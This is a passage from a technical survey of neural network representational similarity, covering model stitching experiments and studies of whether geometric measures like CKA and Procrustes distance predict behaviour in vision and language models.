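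The image experiments above all joined layers at corresponding positions. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) also joined layers at different positions. They trained 16 small ResNets, with 10 to 18 layers, to more than 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10. For each of the 256 ordered pairs, including each network paired with itself, they stitched every block of the first network into every block of the second.

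The stitched networks were accurate whenever the sender's layer was at least as deep as the receiver's, relative to the length of each network. The researchers had expected high accuracy only between layers at similar depths. Activations from near the end of one network worked as input near the beginning of another, even though they then passed through almost all of the receiver's layers. Stitching from an early layer into a late one usually failed. When either network was untrained, accuracy was low for almost all pairs of layers, so the stitches were not simply learning the task themselves.

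Hernandez and colleagues offered two explanations. Deep layers might keep all the information that the receiver's earlier layers need, or at least enough to identify the class. Or the stitch might produce activations that look nothing like the receiver's normal ones but still lead to the right label, which they called the "hacking" hypothesis. They tested this by measuring how far the stitch's output was from the receiver's normal activations. The distance was usually greater after task loss matching than after direct matching, but the difference was too small and inconsistent to settle the question.

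Balogh and Jelasity began with a simpler check. They stitched layers within a single network and tested whether each layer was most similar to itself, as it should be. They also applied stitching to the earlier test of matching layers across retrained networks, using the same ResNet-18 and ViT-Ti classifiers. The table gives the percentage of correct matches.

| Stitching method | Same network, ResNet-18 | Same network, ViT-Ti | Different networks, ResNet-18 | Different networks, ViT-Ti |
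|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss matching, judged by accuracy | 63.75 | 24.17 | 35.28 | 10.00 |
| Direct matching, judged by accuracy | 100 | 100 | 66.39 | 11.85 |
| Direct matching, judged by remaining distance | 100 | 100 | 92.50 | 25.19 |

Task loss matching often rated a layer as more similar to some other layer than to itself. Ties probably explain part of this, because many distant layers gave relative accuracies close to 100% and a fraction of a percentage point could decide which came first. But a measure that scores distant layers almost the same as identical ones is of little use for telling layers apart. Direct matching's perfect score within a network is weak evidence in its favour, because the identity map always matches a layer to itself exactly.

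Balogh and Jelasity then tested the hacking hypothesis with a detector for unusual activations. For each receiving layer, they trained a separate network to classify the layer's normal activations for CIFAR-10 pictures. They trained it further on activations from unrelated pictures so that normal and abnormal activations would get different energy scores. The energy is −log Σ exp(*z*(*k*)), where the *z*(*k*) are the detector's logits. Finally, they ran stitched activations for ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures through the detector.

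The result is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen stitched activation gets a more abnormal score than a randomly chosen normal one. A value of 0.5 means the detector can't distinguish the two kinds, and 1 means it separates them completely.

After task loss matching, the AUROC was close to 1 for most pairs of layers, even though the stitched networks were usually very accurate. The main exceptions were early layers stitched to themselves or to their counterparts in another network. Some layers got abnormal activations even when stitched to themselves, because training had moved the stitch away from the perfect match it started as. With direct matching, the stitched networks that were accurate also had normal-looking activations.

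This is good evidence for the hacking hypothesis in these networks, and a reason to prefer direct matching. However, Balogh and Jelasity tested only image classifiers, and a detector can only identify activations as abnormal relative to the examples it was trained on.

### Colour, noise and birdsong

Even a receiver with normal-looking activations may be using the wrong kind of information. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) built networks known to use different evidence. They gave MNIST digits coloured backgrounds and trained a receiver on images with random background colours, so that only the digit's shape was useful. One sender learned to identify the background colour and ignore the digit. Another was trained only on plain patches of colour.

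They trained and tested each stitch on pictures in which every digit had its own background colour. Both senders appeared fully compatible with the shape-based receiver. The receiver alone had an accuracy of 97.8%, which rose to 99.9% with the colour-patch sender and the stitch placed before the first block.

Because some information about shape might leak through the sender, Smith and colleagues removed the digits from the pictures. They stitched the colour-patch network into a receiver trained on ordinary greyscale digits, then trained and tested the stitch on colour patches labelled as digits, for example red as "0" and green as "1". The stitched network was 100% accurate at every layer, compared with 99% for the receiver on real digits.

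They then replaced the sender's activations with synthetic ones. They picked ten random points in activation space, one per class, and made 6,000 noisy copies of each. Using these copies, they again matched the shape-based receiver's accuracy.

Harder tasks gave similar results in later layers. In one experiment, Smith and colleagues fed 1,000 clusters of random noise into a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. In another, they took an ImageNet network's activations for ten classes of pictures and stitched them into a network that had learned to recognise ten kinds of birdsong from images of the sound. The table gives the accuracy at each stitch position.

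| Stitched network | Before block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Output layer | Receiver on its own task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise into ImageNet network | 4.8 | 4.1 | 96.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 76.1 |
| Pictures into birdsong network | 15.4 | 19.0 | 25.0 | 46.2 | 75.6 | 88.4 | 78.0 |

In most of these experiments, the stitch learned a different task from the receiver, which is not normal practice. Smith and colleagues did this to rule out leaks. The first colour experiment is closer to the usual procedure, because each network could do well on the test pictures using its own kind of evidence.

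The results also give reason to doubt that a gain in accuracy identifies the better representation. On pictures with matching colours and digits, the colour-patch network alone was 68.6% accurate. When Smith and colleagues replaced its early layers with those of the shape-based network, accuracy rose to 98.5%. But the reverse replacement, described above, also raised accuracy, so by this measure each representation would be better than the other. Even stitching the shape-based network into itself raised its accuracy from 97.8% to 99.5%, so the stitch had evidently learned something from its training pictures.

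A gain can depend on the networks being different. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026), which studies stitching as a way to combine large vision models, notes that if a stitch perfectly reproduced the receiver's activations, the sender could add little. In its tests, stitches with a nonlinear step generally beat linear ones. This is useful for building better models, but it makes the accuracy harder to interpret as a measure of similarity.

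### Why well-separated clusters are enough

Suppose a sender places red pictures near (1, 0) and green pictures near (0, 1). The receiver's readout gives the label "0" to activations near (3, 1) and the label "1" to activations near (1, 4). The linear map

*T*(*r*₁, *r*₂) = (3*r*₁ + *r*₂, *r*₁ + 4*r*₂)

sends the centre of the red cluster to (3, 1) and the centre of the green cluster to (1, 4). A slightly unusual red picture at (0.9, 0.1) lands at (2.8, 1.3), which is still close to (3, 1). The stitched network therefore labels red pictures "0" and green pictures "1", although the sender has never processed a digit.

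The same construction works for more classes. In a space of *d* dimensions, an affine map can send up to *d* + 1 cluster centres to any targets, as long as the centres are in general position (for example, no three on one line). A layer of 512 units can therefore handle far more than ten classes. If the clusters are tight enough, the readout gives all their points the intended label. A 1×1 convolution is more restricted because it applies the same small map at every grid position, but it doesn't have to hit a particular target, since many activations lead to the same label.

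Smith and colleagues tested this explanation by spreading out the noise around each centre. With a spread of 0.5, a network trained on MNIST labelled 99.7% of the noise as intended. With a spread of 1.0, it labelled 96.0% as intended, below its 98% accuracy on real digits. They also stitched a digit classifier to itself with every label shifted by one, so that a picture of a 0 had to come out as "1". This worked in the later layers, where the classes are usually better separated, but less well in the early ones.

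The explanation also accounts for the pattern Hernandez and colleagues found. Deep layers tend to gather each class into a cluster, so a stitch can map these clusters almost anywhere. Early layers have not yet separated the classes, and an affine map can't separate them.

An untrained sender is also a weaker safeguard than it seemed, because random layers can keep inputs separated if they are easy to separate. In one test, Smith and colleagues used an untrained network as the sender for colour patches, and the stitched network was 100% accurate at every layer.

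Direct matching has the same problem. If both networks form one cluster per class, regression will map each of the sender's clusters to the receiver's cluster for the same class. The resulting activations can look normal even if one network recognises cats by their shape and the other by a coloured pixel in the corner.

### Training on inputs that the sender cannot tell apart

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026) adds a second requirement, that two networks that use the same evidence should also ignore the same differences between inputs. If the sender's activations for two pictures are almost identical, the stitched network must give almost the same output for both. The receiver on its own should then also treat the two pictures alike.

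To test this, they make a partner *x*′ for every training picture *x*. They begin with random noise and adjust its pixels until

‖*a*(*x*′) − *a*(*x*)‖ / ‖*a*(*x*)‖ ≤ ρ

for some small ρ. They then train the stitch on the partners. The sender processes *x*′, and the target is whatever the receiver computes for *x*′ on its own. Finally, they test the stitched network on ordinary pictures.

Suppose the sender recognises cats by a red pixel. The partner of a cat picture has to keep whatever the sender uses to detect that pixel, but the rest can be noise. A receiver that relies on the animal's shape does not detect a cat in the noise, so its output for the partner has little to do with cats. The sender's clusters are as well separated as before, but the stitch can no longer learn from the training targets which cluster belongs to which class, so it fails on ordinary pictures.

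The targets have to come from the receiver. Training each partner on the correct label of its original picture would be almost the same as ordinary stitching, because the sender's activations for the partner and the original are almost the same. Athanasiadis and colleagues used correct labels as a check and got much the same results with the partners as with the ordinary pictures, so the partners had kept the information that the sender uses.

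They also propose a new objective, functional latent alignment, which matches the receiver's later layers as well as the layer at the stitch. It minimises

Σ *w*ₗ ‖*s*ₗ(*x*) − *b*ₗ(*x*)‖ / ‖*b*ₗ(*x*)‖

where *s*ₗ(*x*) and *b*ₗ(*x*) are the activations at layer *l* in the stitched network and in the receiver alone. The sum runs from the stitched layer to the last layer before the output, and the weights *w*ₗ are normally equal. The aim is a compromise. Direct matching counts every difference at the stitch, including those that later layers discard, while matching only the outputs allows the stitched network to reach them in any way it can.

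Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched four senders into the same CIFAR-10 classifier:

- the classifier itself
- a copy trained from different random weights
- a network that had learned its representation without labels
- a network trained on pictures with an added pixel whose colour gave away the class.

The last network did barely better than chance on pictures without the pixel. Each stitched network's score was its agreement with the receiver, calculated from both networks' probabilities as in CAPA but without the chance correction.

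With ordinary stitching, agreement in the deep layers was high for all four senders under every objective, including direct matching and the new one. With the partners, agreement for the pixel-based sender soon fell to chance. Agreement also declined more steeply for each successive sender in the list, as we would expect if the score reflected differences in what the networks use.

Stitches can also use clues that neither network has learned. Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched a network trained on ten ImageNet classes into the CIFAR-10 classifier, using pictures with the telltale pixels, which neither network had seen in training. Ordinary stitches made some use of the pixels under every objective. With the partners, this use fell greatly, often to almost nothing. No objective was best for every design. In Transformers, matching the receiver's outputs gave the highest agreement but also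 led to more use of the pixels.

The repair also changes the results for adversarially robust networks, which are trained on inputs with small changes chosen to cause mistakes and are therefore harder to mislead. Ordinary stitching suggested that robust and non-robust networks were similar on normal pictures. With the partners, clear differences appeared, and pairs of robust networks were more alike than any other combination. This supports earlier evidence that ordinary networks vary in which differences between inputs they ignore, and that robust training reduces this variation.

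The meaning of a low score is less clear for two ordinary networks. The partners begin as noise and are unlike anything in the receiver's training data, so the networks may disagree about them while using the same evidence on real photographs. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no independent standard of similarity to check their method against, and that they tested only image classifiers.

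### What a success or a failure establishes

If a weak stitch reaches the receiver's accuracy, some affine map can turn the sender's activations into ones that the receiver's readout labels correctly. For a classifier, that may require little more than a sender that separates the classes, which a linear probe could have shown more easily. The two networks may still use different evidence, and the two layers may do different jobs. The high accuracies that Bansal and colleagues found are therefore compatible with the Anna Karenina scenario, but much weaker evidence for it than they seemed in 2021.

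A successful stitch is stronger evidence of shared structure if an untrained sender fails on the same inputs, if direct matching works as well as task loss matching, and if the result still holds after training on the partners. The task also matters. Ten clusters are enough to name ten kinds of object, but predicting the next word requires a different set of probabilities for almost every context, which a stitch would find much harder to achieve by mapping a few clusters to wherever the receiver gives the right output. The language-model results of Chen and colleagues may therefore be better evidence of shared structure than equally accurate results from small image classifiers, although nobody has yet applied the tests with noise and partners to language models. A full comparison also has to test both directions, because the result in one doesn't determine the result in the other.

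Balogh and Jelasity accept that task loss matching can still provide evidence that two representations are not similar. The reasoning is that if even a method this permissive fails, the sender must lack something the receiver needs. Smith and colleagues disagree, because training may have missed a good stitch. When Csiszárik and colleagues trained stitches between the same two networks from 50 random starting points, some did get stuck at poor solutions, whereas starting from the direct-matching solution worked consistently well. The accuracy of a stitched network is therefore only a lower bound on what the best stitch could achieve.

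A failed stitch is more informative if researchers start training it from the direct-matching solution, repeat the training several times, and measure the sender's own accuracy. In one experiment, Smith and colleagues stitched a sender trained on ImageNet pictures with altered textures into a standard ImageNet network. The best accuracy on the altered pictures was 49%, far below the receiver's 76% on normal ones. But the sender alone reached only 56% on the altered pictures, so the stitched network could hardly have matched the receiver's 76%, and its failure to do so is only weak evidence that the two representations are incompatible.

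## Experiments on whether geometric similarity predicts behaviour

Stitching requires training a new layer for every pair of networks, while a geometric score needs only two activation matrices, so it would be convenient if networks with similar geometry reliably behaved alike. To test this, researchers collect many pairs of representations, give each pair a geometric score and a behavioural score, and calculate the correlation (usually Spearman's) between the two. The published correlations range from about 0.9 down to zero, and a few are negative.

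### Changes with a known effect on accuracy

Ding and colleagues borrowed two requirements for distance measures from statistical testing. A measure should be sensitive, rising when a representation loses something that matters for behaviour, and specific, staying low when nothing important has changed. They used BERT to test measures against both requirements.

A test of specificity compared the layers of two copies of BERT pretrained from different random seeds, with results averaged over five such pairs. The copies do much the same job, so layer 7 of one copy should be closer to layer 7 of the other than to distant layers of its own network. With PWCCA, it was closer to every layer of its own network than to layer 7 of the other copy. CKA gave the expected result for layers as few as three steps away (layers 4 and 10), while Procrustes distance did so only for layers four or five steps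 away.

One experiment tested how sensitive geometric similarity measures are by deleting principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest. After each deletion, a linear probe was trained to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The damage counted as detectable once the damaged layer was further from the original than the last layer of a BERT trained from a different random seed. The probe's accuracy was 80% before any deletion, and guessing would give 50%.

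| Measure | Components deleted before the damage was detectable | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA detected the damage only after the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. So BERT's last layer, like the four-input example, has useful information in directions of low variance.

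Ding and colleagues then turned these checks into graded tests. In each test, they took the most accurate representation as a reference and correlated every other representation's distance from it with the difference in accuracy. They chose the most accurate one because two poor models can have the same accuracy but make different mistakes, so a large distance between them would not be an error. The table gives the Spearman correlations. It has no PWCCA results for the image classifier ResNet-14, because that network's layers have more units than there were inputs.

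| What varied | Behaviour | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, seed and layer | Probe for whether a sentence answers a question | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| BERT, seed and layer | Probe for sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| BERT, seed and deleted components | Probe for sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| BERT, fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
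| BERT, pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| BERT, pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| ResNet-14, seed and layer | Probe for 100 kinds of object | 0.49 | 0.51 | – |
| ResNet-14, seed and layer | Probe for house numbers | 0.36 | 0.37 | – |
| ResNet-14, seed | Accuracy on corrupted pictures | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

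Procrustes distance was always the best measure or close to it, which is why Ding and colleagues recommend it. But results varied much more between tests than between measures. All three measures did well when the representations came from different layers or had components removed, and all failed when only the seeds differed and the test was accuracy on antonyms, numbers or corrupted images.

The result for misleading sentence pairs is the most interesting because an ordinary test would miss these differences between the networks. Ding and colleagues used 100 copies of BERT, all fine-tuned (trained further) from the same pretrained model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies did about equally well on ordinary pairs. But their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on pairs such as "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog", where the second sentence reuses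 the words of the first but does not follow from it. Although the researchers recorded activations only for ordinary pairs, copies whose geometry was further from the best copy's tended to do worse on the misleading ones. This tendency is far too weak to predict how well any one copy will do.

### Information that the network does not use

A linear decoder may extract information that the network does not use, so *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?* (Hayne, Jung and Carter, 2024) measured how much deleting groups of units reduced both the network's own accuracy and the decoder's. The networks were convolutional and trained on ImageNet, according to the survey by Klabunde and colleagues, and the deleted units were in their linear layers.

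Hayne and colleagues found that every geometric measure tracked the decoder's loss better than the network's. Procrustes distance and CKA did better on average than the measures based on CCA, but their advantage was smaller when the test was the network's own accuracy.

The four-input example shows why this happens. Suppose the readout of *H* uses only the sign of the second unit. Deleting the first unit changes no output, but deleting the second removes the information the readout needs to produce the labels. CKA between the original and the damaged version is 0.71 in both cases, because *H* spreads the inputs equally along the two units. A geometric measure cannot distinguish the harmless deletion from the harmful one because it depends only on the activations, which do not determine which unit the readout uses.

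*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* shows that CKA and CCA can both be interpreted as the agreement between the best linear decoders for two representations, with different penalties on the decoders' weights. This gives a more general reason to expect both measures to follow what a decoder could extract.

### Twenty-four measures and no overall winner

These studies covered only a few measures. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) applied six tests to 24 measures, using 14 network designs and seven datasets of text, images and graphs (sets of linked items, such as papers that cite one another).

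For two of the tests, the researchers trained ten networks that differed only in their random seed, then correlated the geometric similarity of each pair with the difference in their accuracy or in their individual outputs. For three more tests, they trained groups of networks differently, and pairs from the same group should score as more alike than pairs from different groups. The groups differed in how many training labels were random, how reliably an artificial clue in the input indicated the label, or how heavily the researchers altered the training inputs to make the networks more robust. The last test checks whether nearby layers of one network score as more alike than distant ones.

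No measure did best on all three kinds of data. When Klabunde and colleagues ranked the measures over all six tests, CKA came first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Nearest-neighbour overlap, which few researchers had used for this purpose, came first for images, and measures based on neighbours also did well on graphs. Normalised Procrustes distance was always in the top half. RSA and SVCCA, both popular, did not stand out.

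The next table gives results for one graph network (GraphSAGE), one text network (BERT) and one image network (ResNet-18). The first three columns of numbers are correlations between geometric similarity and output similarity, the latter measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence. The last three show how well each measure separated the groups of networks trained with more and less reliable clues, where 1 is perfect.

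| Measure | Outputs, graphs | Outputs, text | Outputs, images | Clues, graphs | Clues, text | Clues, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Procrustes, normalised | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Procrustes, not normalised | −0.18 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| RSA | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Neighbour overlap | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
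| PWCCA | 0.38 | −0.32 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.99 |

On graphs, one version of Procrustes distance correlated well with outputs, while another that differed only in normalisation correlated slightly negatively. On images, every measure in the table almost perfectly separated the networks that relied on clues, but none came close to ranking ordinary retrained networks by how alike their outputs were. A measure can therefore be good at detecting that two networks have learned to use different evidence but poor at identifying which of ten similar networks behave most alike.

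The correlations are also less certain than they look, because ten networks make only 45 pairs, and these are not independent, since each network appears in nine. ReSi covers only the last hidden layer. The tests with designed groups depend on training having produced the intended difference, but Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully control what a network learns.

### Vision models and the measure neuroscientists use

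One way neuroscientists score a network is by how well a linear formula predicts brain recordings from its activations. This score, called linear predictivity, is the correlation between predicted and actual responses on held-out inputs. For a high score to be evidence that the network and the brain do similar things, linear predictivity between two networks should at least track how similarly they behave. Researchers can test this because they can measure both.

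Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, tested whether geometric similarity predicts behaviour in 19 vision models, including convolutional networks, Transformers and some untrained versions. They trained linear readouts on each model's second-to-last layer and compared the readouts' answers on 20 datasets. Seventeen datasets showed familiar objects, often in unusual forms such as sketches, silhouettes and photographs with added noise. The other three tested recognition of textures, flowers or faces. The behavioural measures included error consistency (κ) and how similarly the readouts confused one class with another. The table gives the average correlation between each geometric measure and behaviour.

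| Measure | Correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| Procrustes distance (as a similarity) | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA | 0.53 |
| Linear predictivity | 0.30 |
| CCA | 0.22 |

Bo and colleagues think linear predictivity does badly because regression is too flexible. Regression can map a complicated arrangement of inputs onto a simpler one, and the activations of trained networks can predict those of untrained ones with high scores. Good predictions of brain activity are still useful for tasks such as controlling a brain–computer interface.

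The untrained networks probably account for part of the high correlations. Bo and colleagues used d′ to quantify how well each measure separated trained from untrained networks. They took the difference between the average similarity of two trained networks and that of a trained and an untrained one, and divided it by the typical spread of the scores. Procrustes distance had a d′ of 3.73, compared with 0.57 for CCA and 0.55 for linear predictivity. Every behavioural measure also separated the two kinds of network clearly, with a d′ of at least 1.68, so a geometric measure that only recognised untrained networks would still correlate with behaviour. If four of the 19 networks were untrained, for example, 66 of the 171 pairs would include at least one of them. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they tested mostly coarse distinctions, and that networks differing only in their starting weights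 remain to be studied.

Their behavioural scores also come from new linear readouts, which use any information a linear formula can extract. Hayne and colleagues found that geometric measures track this kind of information best, so the correlations with the networks' own behaviour might be lower.

### Language models on hard and easy problems

*Comparing Representational and Functional Similarity in Small Transformer Language Models* (Friedman et al., 2023) gives auditing for unsafe behaviour as one reason to study how much a language model's representations reveal about its predictions. An auditor who cleared a new model because its geometry matched that of a safe one would be assuming that models with similar geometry behave similarly, which the experiments above only partly support.

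In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) tested whether geometric similarity predicts behaviour in 16 models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. They used 800 problems, 200 from each of four collections: school mathematics, science, questions that invite a common misconception, and everyday situations where the model has to choose a sensible continuation. Their main figures come from the 91 pairs formed by the 14 smaller models. For each problem, they recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model began to answer.

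Usama and Chang found that models' representations were more alike on hard problems than on easy ones. This is the opposite of what we might expect if models grow alike because they all capture the same reality. The average CKA was 0.897 on the 201 problems that at most four of the 14 models solved, and 0.830 on the 224 that at least ten solved. Nearest-neighbour overlap was also higher on the hard problems, at 0.645 compared with 0.584. When they added the two largest models, CKA was 0.901 on hard problems and 0.839 on easy ones.

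Across the 91 pairs of models, CKA averaged 0.951 on problems where the two models gave different answers and 0.906 on problems where they gave the same answer. It was higher for different answers in 83 of the pairs. The highest average, 0.959, was for problems that both models got wrong.

Usama and Chang show that the geometry of two models can match more closely on questions they answer differently than on questions they answer alike. This is enough to rule out using CKA on a set of questions as a sign that the models agree about them. Because the analysis divided up the problems rather than the pairs of models, it does not show whether pairs with higher CKA agree more or less often overall. The sets being compared also contain different questions, in numbers that vary from pair to pair, and both the choice of questions and their number affect CKA. Calibrating each score against shuffled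 data would have removed some of this uncertainty.

The pattern also varied by subject. CKA was higher on hard problems than on easy ones by 0.110 in science, 0.084 for misconceptions and a negligible 0.007 for everyday situations. In mathematics it was lower on hard problems (0.76) than on easy ones (0.89). Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed must work similarly, while a science question can be answered in several ways. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results and say that it needs a separate test.

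For the other subjects, they propose that a model which can't solve a problem spreads its attention widely over the prompt, and that this blurs the differences between models. In the six models they checked, attention was more diffuse on problems that fewer models solved, with correlations of 0.41 to 0.48 in absolute value. They did not test whether changing the attention would change CKA.

Untrained models were more similar to each other than trained ones on both measures. On all 800 problems, models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864 and a neighbour overlap of 0.592, compared with 0.612 and 0.435 for the trained models. A CKA of 0.85 between two trained language models therefore need not reflect anything they have learned. Usama and Chang conclude that the shared Transformer design makes models alike to begin with, and that training makes them less alike. The trained models'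 CKA of 0.612 on all the problems is well below their scores on the hard and easy problems separately, so CKA values from different parts of the study are not directly comparable.

They also compared earlier and later layers, splitting each model at the first layer where a probe could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. CKA averaged 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it, from which they infer that models process a problem in similar ways but compute their answers differently. However, in another analysis they report a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.274. The size of the drop may depend on how they grouped the layers.

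Finally, they tested whether models share information about their own success. They trained a linear probe to predict from one model's activations whether that model would answer correctly, then applied the probe to a second model. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 55% when the labels were shuffled. Always predicting the more common outcome is a better baseline, and the probe beat its 62.9% accuracy by only about 3 percentage points.

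When Usama and Chang removed the directions that the probe used, 1.5% of the models' answers changed. They take this to mean that the models share the information but hardly use it. However, this test covered only the five problems that all 14 models had solved. On the larger set that at least ten models had solved, removing the directions changed 5.5% of answers on average. With a probe this weak, a small effect may also mean that the probe missed the directions that matter.

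### Language models that play games together

Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of models in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* and found a consistent link between geometric similarity and behaviour. They had each of 23 language models (1 to 72 billion parameters) interact with every other model and with a copy of itself, for a total of 276 pairs. They measured geometric similarity separately, by recording activations for 1,000 Wikipedia passages and averaging CKA over every combination of layers. The scores ranged from 0.106 to 0.92.

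Four of the games reward cooperation:

- **Word guessing.** One model picks a secret word beginning with a given letter and offers a one-word hint, and the other tries to guess the word. They play once for each letter of the alphabet.
- **Public goods.** Each player starts with $100 and decides how much to put into a shared pot, which grows by 30% before the two split it equally. A player who contributes a dollar gets back only 65 cents, but the partner gains 65 cents too.
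- **Divide a dollar.** Each player asks for part of a dollar. If the requests add up to more than a dollar, neither gets anything.
- **Beauty contest.** Each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and scores more the closer it is to two thirds of the average of both numbers.

The last three run for five rounds. To separate the effect of similarity from the skill of the players, Potter and colleagues fitted the model

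outcome = α + β × CKA + *u*ᵢ + *v*ⱼ + error

where *u*ᵢ and *v*ⱼ allow for how well models *i* and *j* do with partners in general. A strong model that succeeds with everyone therefore cannot produce the effect alone. The table gives the estimated increase in each outcome if CKA rose from 0 to 1.

| Game | Outcome | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Word guessing | Correct guesses out of 26 | 88.2% |
| Public goods | Each player's money at the end | 34.8% |
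| Divide a dollar | Each player's money at the end | 29.9% |
| Beauty contest | Each player's total score | 4.5% |

No real pairs had similarity scores as far apart as 0 and 1. The estimated increase in correct guesses from the least to the most similar pairs in the study was 66.2%. All four effects were statistically significant. Similarity can have little effect in the beauty contest, because the best strategy is for both players to choose 0, and at least one model did so whatever its partner chose.

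In four creative tasks, pairs of models pooled their ideas, then each model wrote a story, a short biography, a haiku or a benefit of going on holiday. More similar pairs produced less varied work. The effect was largest for haiku, where a rise in CKA from 0 to 1 was associated with 3.4 fewer distinct poems out of ten. Writing quality showed no clear trend. Models with more similar partners also wrote work closer to what they had written alone, which is not very surprising, since a partner with similar ideas adds little to the pool.

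Potter and colleagues tested several other explanations for their results. One was that similar models make similar choices. After they controlled for the gap between the players' choices, CKA still predicted the outcome in the public goods game and divide a dollar, but no longer did in the beauty contest. The main results also held after they corrected for differences in general ability, measured by a standard test of knowledge.

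A further analysis controlled for whether the two models were identical, came from the same family, shared a tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) or differed in size. CKA remained the strongest predictor of cooperation, but moving from the bottom to the top of its range raised the outcome by only 0.06 standard deviations. This seems tiny beside an increase of 66.2%, but the two figures may be compatible, because the combined analysis pools games with very different scores, and differences between the games could make up most of that standard deviation. Still, the larger figure overstates how much similarity matters once we know which models are related.

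The study can't show that similar geometry causes cooperation, since Potter and colleagues did not alter any model's representation. They suggest that CKA may stand in for factors that are hard to measure, such as how much training data two models share. CKA also gave some odd results, such as the lowest similarity of any pair for the 4-billion and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, which belong to the same family. A few extreme activations can have this effect on CKA, although the same trends appeared with other versions of the measure.

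### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. CCA and linear predictivity allow so much freedom in matching two representations that they can miss differences in behaviour, and in ReSi, PWCCA correlated negatively with the similarity of BERT's outputs. Normalised Procrustes distance is a sensible first choice because it did reasonably well in the studies by Ding et al., Klabunde et al. and Bo et al. However, the studies of language models relied mainly on CKA.

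The choice of behaviour matters at least as much. For the same ten copies of BERT in ReSi, CKA had a correlation of 0.48 with the similarity of their outputs and −0.06 with the similarity of their accuracy. Cooperation need not involve similar behaviour, and identical behaviour can even prevent it. If two players dividing a dollar each ask for 60 cents, both get nothing because their requests add up to more than a dollar.

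The choice of layer made little difference in Bo and colleagues' vision models, where layers 60 to 80% of the way through ranked the pairs of models much as the second-to-last layer did, with an average correlation of 0.86. It made more difference in language models. Potter and colleagues found the strongest link with cooperation and novelty in the first third of the layers, and suggest that the link depends on a shared understanding of basic word meanings. Usama and Chang found no difference between hard and easy problems in the early layers, and the largest difference near the end. These two findings are compatible, because Potter and colleagues studied which pairs of models are alike, while Usama and Chang studied which problems make models alike.

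The link between geometric similarity and behaviour may also depend on the choice of inputs. Potter and colleagues got similar results whether they measured CKA on Wikipedia passages, mathematics problems or questions about misconceptions. They contrast this with *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, which found that the link depends on the dataset.

The correlation between geometric distance and behaviour probably depends most on how much the networks in a study differ from one another. Suppose a geometric distance equals the true difference in behaviour plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the true differences have a standard deviation of 2, the correlation between distance and behaviour is 2/√(2² + 1²), or about 0.89. If they have a standard deviation of 0.1, it is about 0.10, even though the measure is just as accurate. A collection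 that includes both trained and untrained networks is closer to the first case. Networks of one design that differ only in their seed are usually close to the second, which fits the correlation of 0.06 for ResNet-14 on corrupted pictures.

Including networks with different architectures can also make a measure worse at predicting behaviour. Bo and colleagues found that a measure that matches individual units between networks separated convolutional networks from Transformers with a d′ of 1.61. No behavioural measure exceeded 0.61, because the two kinds of network made broadly similar mistakes. Much of the distance that such a unit-matching measure finds between a convolutional network and a Transformer therefore reflects their architecture and has little bearing on their behaviour.

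## Does the same behaviour force the same geometry?

The experiments so far show how geometry and behaviour vary together in networks that researchers happened to train, but a theorem can establish what must hold for any two networks. If two networks give the same outputs for every input, how different can their representations be? The answer depends heavily on whether the outputs match exactly or only approximately.

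This is a question of identifiability, the extent to which a model's input-output behaviour determines its internal representation. A network's outputs can largely determine its last representation, the one it turns directly into logits (the scores behind its probabilities). They never determine the weights, since we can reorder a layer's units without changing any output.

### Identical outputs fix the last layer up to a linear map

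Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved this for networks that compute their probabilities in the standard way. Let *f*(*x*) be the last representation of an input *x*, a list of *M* activations, and let *g*(*y*) be the list of *M* readout weights for label *y*. The logit for *y* is the dot product *f*(*x*)·*g*(*y*), and softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

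*p*(*y*) = exp(*f*(*x*)·*g*(*y*)) / Σ exp(*f*(*x*)·*g*(*k*))

Many papers call *f*(*x*) the embedding and *g*(*y*) the unembedding. Ordinary classifiers have this form, and so do language models such as BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose labels are the tokens that could fill a position. The network that computes *f* can have any architecture.

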